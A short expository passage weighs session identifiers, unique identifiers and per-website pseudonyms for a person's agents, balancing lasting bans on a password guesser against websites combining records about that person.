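The session identifier would be enough to protect Ezra's other clients, but the password guesser could start a new session and try again. A unique identifier would make the ban last. But if several websites received the same identifier, they could combine their records of what that person's agents had done. Using a separate pseudonym for each website would make this much harder.
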